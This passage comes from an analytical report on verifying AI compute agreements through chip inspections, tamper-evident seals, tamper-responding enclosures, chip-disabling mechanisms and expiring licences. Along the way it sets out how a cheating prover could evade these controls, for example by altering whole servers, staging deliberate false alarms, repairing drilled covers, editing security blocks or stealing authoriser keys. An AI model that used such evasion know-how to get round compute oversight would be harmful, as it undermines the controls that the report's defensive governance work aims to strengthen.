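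The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside servers, which commonly hold eight AI chips each. If the prover alters whole servers, the inspector learns little more from examining all eight chips in a server than from examining one. Examining 300 chips from 38 servers would then give a 32% chance of detection instead of 95%. Inspectors should take one chip from each of 300 servers, though this means opening many more machines.

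A prover may also have honest reasons to restrict inspections, because inspectors could copy model weights, learn how a rival builds its clusters or sabotage equipment. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear arms control, where the host country's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Seals help protect secrets because an inspector can photograph the outside of an enclosure without seeing inside. Laboratory examination is much harder to reconcile with secrecy, since the inspector would take away, or at least dismantle, a chip that may still hold data. The two sides could examine chips together in a laboratory on the owner's territory, with the verifier bringing its own instruments and the owner checking what leaves the building.

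### False alarms and ambiguous findings

An innocent prover can also fail an inspection, because seals get knocked, cleaners damage labels and materials age. White and colleagues assembled 83 of their prototype seals for testing. One changed colour without tampering, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. These faults would cause little trouble, because an installer would see them and use another seal. Ageing was a worse problem, because after three or four months at room temperature the seals could become dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for broken ones. Heat sped this up, with visible darkening within four days at 55 °C, which is discouraging for a seal that might sit behind a hot server.

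The sampling formula also gives the chance of a false alarm. If an inspector wrongly suspects 1% of untouched chips, 300 inspections of an honest fleet have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Perfect inspectors would have the same 95% chance of catching a prover who had altered 1% of the chips, so a single alarm would be very weak evidence of tampering. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 26% in one round of 300 inspections and 97% over a year of monthly rounds.

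A figure for how often inspectors recognise tampering is useful only alongside their rate of false alarms. An inspector who decides by tossing a coin will flag half of the altered chips, but also half of the untouched ones. Johnston describes a test in which 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference examined food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had tampered with, and did no better than random guessing.

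Inspectors can make fewer false accusations if they accept that they will miss more real tampering. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the verifier inspects 300 chips, waiting for two alarms instead of one before acting cuts an honest prover's risk of accusation from 26% to about 4%. It also cuts the chance of catching a prover who has altered 1% of the chips from 96% to 84%, even if inspectors recognise every altered chip. Johnston and Garcia think that in most uses of seals a false accusation is about as bad as a missed attack. They make an exception where a reliable forensic test can settle the matter afterwards, and for chips such a test could be well worth its cost. If a laboratory wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred false alarms, and its mistakes were independent of the inspector's, the risk of wrongly accusing an honest prover over a year of 3,600 inspections would be 4% instead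 of 97%.

A dishonest prover could also cause false alarms on purpose. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who set off a bank's alarm every night until the police stop coming, and only then break in. Similarly, a prover could let seals break in ways that look accidental until the verifier gets used to broken seals. To discourage this, an agreement could require extra inspections whenever the number of broken seals exceeds a set limit, whatever the explanation.

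Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts like those in some arms control treaties. If this didn't settle the matter, it could investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes the whole inventory of a nuclear facility. This is slow and expensive, which gives an honest prover a reason to look after its seals. After that, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access and, in an emergency, demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

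They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that a prover cannot commit a large violation through many small, deniable ones. This is reasonable as deterrence, but it will sometimes penalize innocent provers. States may find this hard to accept unless the penalty is mild and reversible, such as a temporary increase in inspections.

### The nuclear model and its limits

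For companies and non-state groups, Ansari requires only that tampering cost more than complying. For states, the standard is tamper evidence, modelled on nuclear inspection. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that inspectors could find in the hardware, in cross-sections of chips or in the chip registry. Petrie and Aarne similarly propose that nobody should be able to tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. This standard does not require a perfect enclosure, and the sampling arithmetic supports it as long as the violation requires many altered chips and inspectors have a fair chance of recognising one.

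Nuclear safeguards show that inspection on this scale is possible. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman, which would be enough for 300 seal checks at each of more than 50 data centres. NEI Magazine reports that in 2023 IAEA inspectors carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites and spent over 14,000 days there. Ansari judges that states could begin physical inspections now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

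Chips offer fewer independent checks than nuclear material does. The IAEA supplements seals by keeping accounts of nuclear material, taking environmental samples and using satellite images, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Uranium has physical properties that an inspector can measure, while a chip with altered firmware may look and weigh the same as an unaltered one. Baker and colleagues would therefore add whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, since altering thousands of chips requires people who might disclose it.

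Seals and inspections also reveal tampering only after it has happened. If inspectors find altered meters in June, the prover may have finished training a forbidden model in April and copied it to another site. The discovery can still lead to penalties, and the risk of being caught may have deterred other violations, but the prover still has the model. The time between inspections therefore has to be short compared with the time a violation takes, which may be only weeks if the prover has many chips.

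Inspection does not help against a state that has openly left the agreement. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the safeguards.

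## Enclosures that detect a break-in

An enclosure with its own sensors can react while an attack is under way, without waiting for an inspector. It has four parts. The boundary is a wall or wrapping around the hardware, and sensors measure some property of the boundary or of the space inside it. A decision circuit compares the sensor readings with a stored reference and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Backup power keeps the sensors and the circuit running when someone unplugs the machine. The alarm might erase keys or destroy the chip.

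An attacker could target any part of the detection system. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) treats even a brief loss of power as a break-in, because someone could have altered the monitoring circuit while it was off. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that defeating one is not enough. The alarm threshold is probably hardest to get right. If it is too low, heat or vibration will set off the alarm, and if it is too high, the sensors will miss a thin drill.

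### Conductive meshes

The established method is to surround the hardware with fine conducting tracks, so that anyone who cuts through the wall also cuts a track. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes two commercial examples. Both are cryptographic modules, which store and use secret keys. IBM's 4765 has its whole circuit board wrapped in a flexible plastic envelope, which is covered in hard, opaque resin. The envelope is printed with four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside constantly measures the tracks' electrical resistance and erases the keys if the resistance changes. The layout varies from one device to the next, so an attacker cannot map one and reuse the map. HP's Atalla module is much simpler. It has two covers clamped over the circuit board, with a single loop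 of track 1 mm wide and 1 mm gaps.

The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that a mesh is certain to detect. If tracks and gaps are equally wide, a hole three times that width severs a track wherever the attacker drills. Tracks of 0.1 mm therefore detect any hole of 0.3 mm or more. By the same rule, HP's mesh would be certain to detect only holes of about 3 mm or more. Other designs measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge, which changes when an object comes close.

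Meshes of this kind need battery power from the day they leave the factory, and HP's module uses ten batteries. If the batteries run down, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure the device is intact. Rough handling or extreme temperatures in transit can also cause a false alarm, so makers typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. A bank buying a few modules may tolerate this, but it would be a considerable nuisance for a company buying 100,000 AI chips.

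Sensing methods are still improving. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes a technique that sends a pulse along a conductor and times the echoes with a resolution better than 200 picoseconds. A signal in a wire travels roughly 4 cm in that time, and the pulse has to go out and back, so the echoes could locate damage to within about 2 cm.

### Radio waves inside the case

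A mesh has to cover every surface, which is difficult for something as large as a server. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case instead. One transmits at frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, and the other receives the signal after it bounces off the walls and components. An object that enters the case changes the reflections. The system measures the signal at 500 frequencies in about a quarter of a second, compares each measurement with an earlier reference and averages the differences into one number.

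To test it, the team had a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. A working Dell server was a harder test, because its fans and changing temperature also affect the reflections. Over ten days, with the processors alternating between idle and full load, the system detected a 1 mm needle inserted 40 mm deep at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms. That result required an expensive laboratory instrument, but with radio chips costing less than $5, the system still detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

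These results are promising but somewhat overstate how well the system works. The needle could reach 170 positions in the server, and the team left out 53 of them, nearly all in areas that the antennas covered poorly. More antennas might improve the coverage. The team also set the threshold just high enough that no reading from the untouched server would count as an alarm, so the analysis was certain to show no false alarms.

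The system also had blind spots near the walls. In the empty box, it detected a needle only after the needle had gone in about 10 mm, and Staat and colleagues expect that the underside of a server's main circuit board would be poorly protected. They did not test non-metallic tools, attackers who had studied the system, or the effects of cold, damp and shocks during shipping. The lid already had holes in it, whereas a real attacker might have to drill them, which could set off the alarm. The measuring equipment was outside the case, but in a real system it would have to be inside, where the system could protect it too.

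Fans can make radio-based tamper detection much less reliable, as Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) found in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle into a desktop computer and used a band of frequencies much narrower than 7 GHz, because a 7 GHz band could interfere with other radio users. With the fan off, the system missed 24% of needle insertions and gave no false alarms. When they switched the fan on, 83% of readings from the untouched computer counted as alarms. Raising the alarm threshold eliminated these false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of insertions.

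To solve this, they put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, with a controller that can switch each one between two states. They tuned the panel while the fan was running to find a setting at which the fan hardly affected the signal. False alarms fell to 2.4% of readings and missed insertions to 20%. That is still far too many false alarms for a system that checks constantly, since one reading a second would produce a false alarm about every 42 seconds. When they also reset the threshold, their sample had no false alarms, but the system missed 23% of insertions.

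The panel may also help against an attacker who builds a copy of the server, learns how an intrusion changes the signal, and transmits another signal to cancel the change. If the panel is in a secret, random setting, the attacker does not know what to cancel. Using measurements from the real case, the team calculated that such an attacker would escape detection less than 10% of the time at the best frequencies.

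### Walls that contain the key

An enclosure based on a physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery to guard a stored key, because it computes the key each time the machine starts. A circuit inside measures tiny random differences between conductors in the wall and derives the key from them, and the machine uses the key to decrypt data it needs. If someone drilled through the wall while the machine was off, the measurements will have changed and the circuit will compute the wrong key. Once the machine is running, however, the key is in its memory, so the enclosure still needs active sensors.

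Vincent Immler and colleagues presented an early version, a batteryless envelope that wraps around a circuit board, in *B-TREPID* (2018). It measures 18.5 by 9 cm and is about 0.3 mm thick, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022). Two layers of 16 copper electrodes cross at 256 points, and the circuit compares pairs of crossings to get 128 values. A single 0.3 mm hole cuts two electrodes and destroys about 80 bits of the secret, which an attacker would have to guess from about 10²⁴ possibilities.

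Immler and colleagues later replaced the custom-made envelope with a cover of ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. They measured 115 covers and drilled into several. They estimated that a 0.3 mm hole puts at least 23 of the 128 values out of range, and they counted 47 in one cover.

Immler and colleagues then tried repairing the damage, under conditions that favoured the attacker. After they repaired a 5 mm hole, 18 values were still wrong, a loss of about 62 bits. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight were wrong. At the same rate per value, that is about 28 bits, or some 200 million guesses, which a computer could try quickly. The attacker would still need the remaining measurements, and the researchers could not see how to get them, or do anything else useful, through one hole of that size. A separate check on the total capacitance at each crossing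 also revealed both repairs. They did not test an attack that patches one cover with pieces of another, because they lacked the tools.

Heat also changes the measurements. The circuit has to correct for these changes or an honest owner would lose the key on a hot day, but the same correction could undo some of the damage from a drill. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 °C and 60 °C. In a representative group of values, the drift after compensation was under 130 points on their measuring scale, while a value counts as destroyed when it shifts by 500. Garb and colleagues analysed measurements from the same type of cover and found larger changes. Most values stayed within 700 points of their reference, but the largest shift, at 60 °C, was 1,500, so heat can look like drilling. They designed an error-correcting code that tolerates the heat but still leaves an attacker who has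 drilled through the cover with 100 bits to guess. They have tested it only in simulation.

### The record of certified modules

Cryptographic modules have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades, and the US standard FIPS 140 grades the modules on four levels. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets in response. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

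Few products reach level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. That count is now out of date because the standard has changed. *Certificate #4558* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST issued for IBM's 4770 module under the older FIPS 140-2, had an end date of 21 September 2026. According to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, all FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical that day. An expired certificate does not mean that anyone has broken the device. Makers must recertify their products under FIPS 140-3, and sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025) lists a Private Machines product as awaiting review in September 2025.

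The ENFORCER SRX1, another Private Machines product, is probably the nearest precedent for an AI server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes it as the first cloud-ready server certified to level 4. A level 4 enclosure can therefore probably be as large as a server, but this doesn't show that it could handle the heat of AI chips.

Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines modules, although someone did break an older IBM module. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who used needles to get past the tamper detection of two simpler products, both card payment terminals.

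This record reveals little about attacks by states, which would have every reason to keep a success secret. Makers also keep their designs secret, so independent researchers have had limited opportunity to look for flaws. A certificate also doesn't measure how much an attack would cost. HP's module obtained certificates at both level 3 and level 4. Both versions had the same coarse mesh, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range.

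A state that owns a large AI cluster would have thousands of identical enclosures to practise on. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional one. For compute verification, that cost matters more than whether a state can defeat a single enclosure, because a large violation may require opening thousands.

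### Getting the heat out

None of the prototypes above enclosed an AI chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Seventy-two of these chips, the number in a rack of Nvidia's NVL72 system, would give off up to 86 kilowatts. IBM specifies its 4765 module for surroundings between 10 °C and 35 °C.

One option is to put the boundary between the chip and its cooler, but then all the heat has to pass through it. Suppose the chip has a surface of 16 square centimetres and the boundary is a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. To carry 1,200 watts, the film would have to be 375 °C hotter on the chip's side than on the cooler's, which would destroy the chip. With copper of the same thickness, the difference would be about 0.2 °C. The boundary would therefore have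 to be almost entirely metal or another good heat conductor, which rules out an ordinary plastic mesh.

The other option is to enclose the cooler along with the chip and let the heat out through the wall. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. But air cooling also needs fans, and the desktop experiment showed that even one fan can seriously disrupt radio sensing.

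Liquid cooling seems easier to combine with an enclosure than air cooling, since pipes need smaller openings than air does. The NVL72 already needs liquid cooling to pack its chips so closely. The pipes could pass through the wall, with some barrier inside them that lets liquid through. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. This would avoid an open channel to the chips, but the pump and any leaks inside the enclosure would be hard to repair.

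### How much to enclose

The boundary could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips, a rack or the building. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and some could follow existing standard sizes for trays and racks. But an attacker who opens one reaches every chip inside, and a larger surface has more places where flaws can occur. A boundary on the chip itself might force the attacker to use equipment such as a focused ion beam, though any data leaving the chip would then need encryption. Petrie and Aarne favour using both an outer enclosure and a boundary on the chip, so that an attacker has to get through the enclosure before bringing tools near the chip.

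The main argument against large enclosures is that they need to be opened for repairs more often. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, but the more chips it holds, the sooner one is likely to fail. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year and the owner wants to use the chips for three years. A sealed tray of eight chips would then have a 71% chance of losing at least one in that time. A rack of 72 would almost certainly lose at least one, and would lose about ten on average.

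The owner could seal in spare chips to take over from those that fail. At the same failure rate, a tray that needs eight working chips would have a 63% chance of still having them after three years with one spare, 84% with two and 94% with three. A rack that needs 72 would have about a 95% chance with 18 spares. Larger enclosures need proportionally fewer spares (25% extra for the rack, compared with 38% for the tray) because random failures average out over a larger group, but each successful break-in exposes more chips.

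Either margin would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, and perhaps 20% with strong political support. The owner could reduce the cost by using the spares from the start and accepting a gradual loss of capacity. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in the NVL72, where chips connect through a central hub, than in the grid that links Google's AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

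An enclosure could also be designed to be reopened and closed again. A mesh does not allow this, but a radio system can record a new reference after a repair. As with resealing, the verifier would have to be present, because otherwise the owner could record an altered state as the new reference.

### False alarms

Even very reliable enclosures will cause false alarms in a large fleet. If 100,000 chips each have their own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the owner can expect 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If each enclosure held eight chips and had the same alarm rate, there would be 12 or 13 false alarms a year, but they would still affect about 100 chips in total.

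If every alarm destroyed the chip, the loss would be tolerable. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 100 chips would cost $3 million, or 0.1% of the value of the fleet. The bigger difficulty is telling false alarms from real ones. With 100 false alarms expected a year, chance will commonly move the total up or down by about ten, so a prover who set off ten alarms while practising attacks would not stand out. The verifier would have to examine every enclosure that raised an alarm, and the owner would have to keep each one untouched until then.

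Extra sensors cause more false alarms if any one of them can trigger the response. Ten independent sensors, each with a 0.1% yearly false-alarm rate, would give about 1,000 false alarms a year across the fleet. Requiring two sensors to trigger would prevent most of these, but an attacker might then get in by setting off only one.

It would also take a large trial to show that an enclosure is this reliable. As a rule of thumb, if a trial produces no false alarms, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below three divided by the trial's total running time across all enclosures. The radio experiment ran for ten days with one server, so it could not rule out a rate of about 110 false alarms a year, even if the team had fixed the threshold in advance. To show that the rate is below 0.1% a year, a developer would have to run 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm.

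## Disabling a chip that has been tampered with

Detecting a break-in is useful only if the response denies the attacker what they want. Erasing a model's weights or a signing key is enough if the attacker wants those, but if a state has left an agreement and wants the chip's computing power, the chip itself has to stop working. Petrie and Aarne reserve permanent disablement for cases like the state's. To protect data, they would instead erase it along with all the keys, and have every chip send frequent "all OK" signals so that someone investigates any chip that stops sending them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the same range of responses, from erasing secrets to self-destruction, but finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

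### Four ways to respond

Erasing keys is the most mature response to tampering, and commercial cryptographic modules such as IBM's already do it. This protects the keys, but the attacker can still study the circuits, as *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) points out. Attackers often have more than one chip, so what they learn from a chip that has erased its keys may help them attack the next one.

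A second response is to change the chip's fuses or antifuses, which are permanent one-time switches. A fuse starts as a connection that a voltage breaks, while an antifuse starts as a gap that a voltage closes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip that works only while they are in a particular pattern. An alarm would change many of them, and the chip would permanently stop working. Designers have to plan for this before manufacture, so it cannot be added to existing chips.

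The response might also be slow. Suppose it takes 10 microseconds to change one antifuse. Changing a million of them one after another would take 10 seconds, while changing them in groups of 1,000 would take 10 milliseconds. Changing an antifuse also requires a higher voltage than normal operation, as *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains. James Petrie warns in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an attacker may be able to disable the source of that voltage.

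A third option is to damage the chip with excess voltage. Petrie and Aarne propose charging large capacitors during normal operation and discharging them into critical components when someone tampers with the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so it suits retrofitting.

*Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a circuit, built by researchers at the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell, that destroys the part of a chip that generates its key. The circuit applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than one, which ruins their insulation, and the extra current also breaks some of the wires. The team demonstrated it on a test chip made with a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*. Such a chip could destroy itself if someone tampered with its metal case, according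 to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. To disable an AI chip this way, designers would have to put similar circuits in parts that it cannot run without.

The most destructive response to tampering uses a layer of reactive material on the chip. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on module that destroyed a silicon chip in under 10 milliseconds and needs no special chip design. A follow-up project, described in *Pyrotechnical safety-critical system* by France's research funding agency, ANR, aims to produce a version for memory chips within 30 months. That version would rely on an external trigger rather than its own sensors. AI chips are larger, run hot for years and sit next to other expensive chips, so a design for memory chips may not suit them.

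Speed matters because the attacker keeps working until the response takes effect. De Vincenti describes a polymer that expands when heated and cracks a thin silicon chip in under 10 seconds. A drill moving at one millimetre per second could advance up to 10 millimetres in that time, compared with a hundredth of a millimetre if the response took 10 milliseconds.

| Response | Speed | Readiness | Can it be retrofitted? | What survives |
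|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | Milliseconds with active sensors | In commercial use | Yes, within an added enclosure | The whole chip, which may still be usable |
| Changing fuses or antifuses | Depends on how many change at once | Common components, but a proposal for disabling AI chips | No | Most circuits, in a pattern that does not work |
| Destructive voltage | Probably fast with capacitors | Shown on a test chip for one small circuit | Capacitors yes, built-in circuits no | Any part that the voltage does not reach |
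| Reactive material | Under 10 milliseconds in a test | Experimental | Yes, as an add-on | Probably the board and nearby components |

### Why an erased key may not stop the chip

If a tamper alarm erases the key that a chip uses to sign its usage reports, the chip can no longer produce a valid report, and the verifier will notice. This is a serious problem for a prover who is cheating in secret. But the chip's arithmetic circuits still work, so a state that has openly left the agreement, and no longer needs valid reports, can keep using the chip.

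Erasing a key stops the chip only if the key protects something the chip needs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the chip needs to start. For example, the chip could store its firmware encrypted and need the key to read it. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because obtaining an unencrypted copy of the firmware once would unlock all the attacker's chips. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

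It would be better to erase information that differs from chip to chip, such as the calibration constants for a chip's input and output connections, which O'Gara and colleagues mention. An attacker could not simply copy these constants from another chip, but might be able to measure them again using the manufacturer's tuning procedure. Erasing a key therefore protects a secret stored only on that chip well, but is much less effective at preventing further use of the chip.

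### Licences that run out

All these responses depend on sensors that notice the tampering. An expiring licence does not, because the chip stops by default unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. In Petrie's version, the process has five steps:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The nonce goes to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser could be a regulator or a group of states.
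3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuits. If the signature is valid and the nonce matches, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

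The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that the chance of a new nonce matching one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 10⁻²⁵. Reading the public key out of the chip does not let an attacker forge a licence, because that takes the private key, which stays with the authoriser.

The chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, because the owner could easily block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet, shielding it from radio signals or moving it to an unknown place. Blocking messages also blocks renewals, so the chip stops when its current licence expires. If a state leaves the agreement, the authoriser can stop signing new licences for that state's chips.

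However, the chips keep working until their allowance runs out. With three-month licences, a state could have up to three months of computing left after it leaves. It might have more if it had secretly left chips idle to save up their allowance. Petrie and Aarne would reduce this risk by requiring usage reports, and limiting how much allowance a chip can store would also help. Shorter licences leave less time for a violation, but they create more work for operators and make renewal delays more disruptive.

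Nonces also require data to leave the building, which may worry the owner of a data centre that is cut off from the internet for security. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but a chip that generates 10,000 separate 128-bit nonces would send out 160 kilobytes each time. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so the owner could not easily check that they contain no secrets. Licences with serial numbers avoid this problem because they need no message from the chip and could arrive through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. But these licences depend on memory that an attacker could tamper with.

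### Thousands of separate locks

In Petrie's design, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip would generate its own nonce, check its own licence and control a small but essential operation, such as some of the chip's addition or the routing of data packets. The design is meant mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, and ideally to stop a state that attacks the chips openly from doing so too.

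Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures uses about 36,000 (9,000 logic gates at four transistors each), and the random number generator can use as few as 70. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of its area.

An attacker would have to alter the blocks without ruining the chip. If there are *b* blocks to alter and the chip independently survives each attempt with probability *p*, it survives them all with probability *p*ᵇ.

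| Chance that one attempt spares the chip (*p*) | 1,000 blocks | 5,001 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |

With 10,000 blocks, an attacker who ruins the chip in one attempt out of 10,000 would succeed with 37% of chips, while one who ruins it in one attempt out of 1,000 would succeed with only about one in 22,000. The success rate depends roughly on *b*(1 − *p*), the expected number of fatal mistakes per chip.

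Nobody has published a reliable value of *p* for such a chip. Petrie argues it would be low because the features of an advanced chip are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. Designers could lower it further by placing the security transistors next to the logic they control. Even if every edit succeeded, altering 10,000 blocks at ten minutes each would take 69 days of continuous work on a single chip.

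The value of *b* is uncertain too. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that it must defeat a majority. For *p* = 0.999, needing only 5,001 of the 10,000 blocks would raise the chance of success about 150-fold, to 0.67%. A chip can also be useful when parts of it do not work, and chip makers commonly sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off. If each block controlled only its own core, an attacker might unlock half of the cores and accept half the speed. The blocks therefore need to control paths that the whole chip depends on. Petrie proposes checking the layout to ensure that several blocks guard every path.

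### When the blocks fail together

The formula assumes that success with one block is independent of success with the others, which is unlikely to be true. Suppose the attacker's equipment works well on half of the chips, with *p* = 0.9999, and badly on the other half, with *p* = 0.9981. The average *p* is still 0.999, but the attacker now succeeds with 18% of chips instead of 0.0045%, because each chip in the better half has a 37% chance of surviving and the rest have almost none.

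An attack on something that the blocks share would do far more damage. A flaw in the signature check would be present in every block with that design, and someone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue valid licences to all of them. If the attacker has such a shortcut with probability *q*, its chance of unlocking a chip is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵇ

With *q* = 5% and *p* = 0.999, the chance is about 5%, over 1,000 times higher than without the shortcut. Adding more blocks can't bring it below 5%, and the same shortcut would probably work on the whole fleet.

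Petrie proposes mixing several types of block in each chip, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Some would use other signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others would build each nonce from the block's identity and a count of past licences, instead of using a random number generator. With daily licences, 2,000 antifuses could keep that count for five years.

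Another type would use no cryptography. The authoriser and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to include 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year with a one-second delay between attempts. But the attacker could make guesses on many blocks at once, so the delay would not multiply with the number of blocks.

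If each of three designs had an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three had one would be 0.0125%. However, someone who broke into the authoriser's offices might steal the keys for every design at once. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist attacks that infer secrets from power use or electromagnetic emissions, or that cause errors during a check. If similar circuitry made the blocks five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100. Keeping the total to 0.5% would leave room for only 2,000 blocks, and an attacker with *p* = 0.999 would then succeed on 14% of chips.

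This objection applies only partly to Petrie's main design. Its blocks store no secret key, so they need less protection against leaks, though they still need protection against induced errors. Some of the alternative blocks do store secrets, so the objection applies to any mix that includes them. Petrie cites a compact encryption circuit that resists such leaks and estimates that tens of thousands of these circuits would fit in less than 1% of a chip's area. Space alone may therefore not rule out the design, but the size and security of a complete block will remain estimates until someone builds and attacks one.

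### Accidents and sabotage

Redundant blocks make a chip harder to unlock but also more likely to be disabled by accident. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly disabling the chip during its life, about 1% of chips will fail, or about 1,000 in a fleet of 100,000. Petrie expects normal chip testing to keep such flaws rare, as it does for other components.

Licences can also cause delays when the hardware is working properly. In Petrie's design, a chip loses its allowance whenever it loses power. Petrie and Aarne mention a training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If the cluster had waited ten minutes for a new licence each time, the delays would have totalled 78 hours, or 6% of the length of the run.

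A broken connection to the authoriser could cause a longer failure. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. The worst outcome of an accident or attack would be losing every copy of the authoriser's private key, which would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. The authoriser would need backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

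Slowing a chip down by mistake would do less harm than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) criticises full shutdown because it also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In the paper's simulations, restricting the memory built into an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cut its performance by up to 80%. The controls are meant to restrain dangerous AI models as well as malicious users, but the paper assumes that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, which a treaty could not assume.

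A partial slowdown is also a weak penalty for an owner with many chips. After an 80% cut, 100,000 chips could still do as much work as 20,000 unrestricted ones. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND that would cut performance to 1%, leaving the same owner with the equivalent of 1,000 chips. A cut that deep would stop most large violations, but if it were imposed by mistake, it would disrupt an honest owner almost as much as a shutdown.

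### Coercion and approval by several parties

A state that controls the licences could refuse them to a rival during a trade dispute, even if the rival had kept to the agreement. A government could use the switch against its own critics, or leading AI companies could persuade the government to hold back their competitors. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that an honest authority would be a target for outsiders who want to disrupt AI work.

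The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, had a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. Nuclear safeguards offer no precedent for a remote off-switch, because, as Ansari notes, the IAEA has no power of its own to disable nuclear facilities remotely.

The main remedy is to require several parties to approve each licence. Each of *n* parties holds its own key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least *k* of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne describe this method for approving changes to a chip's rules, and it would work for licences too.

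If *k* is high, a few parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and if it is low, a few can license forbidden work. In an agreement between only two states, requiring both signatures lets either state shut down the other's chips, while requiring one lets each state license itself. With a neutral third party and *k* = 2, neither state could do either alone, but the third party would decide every dispute.

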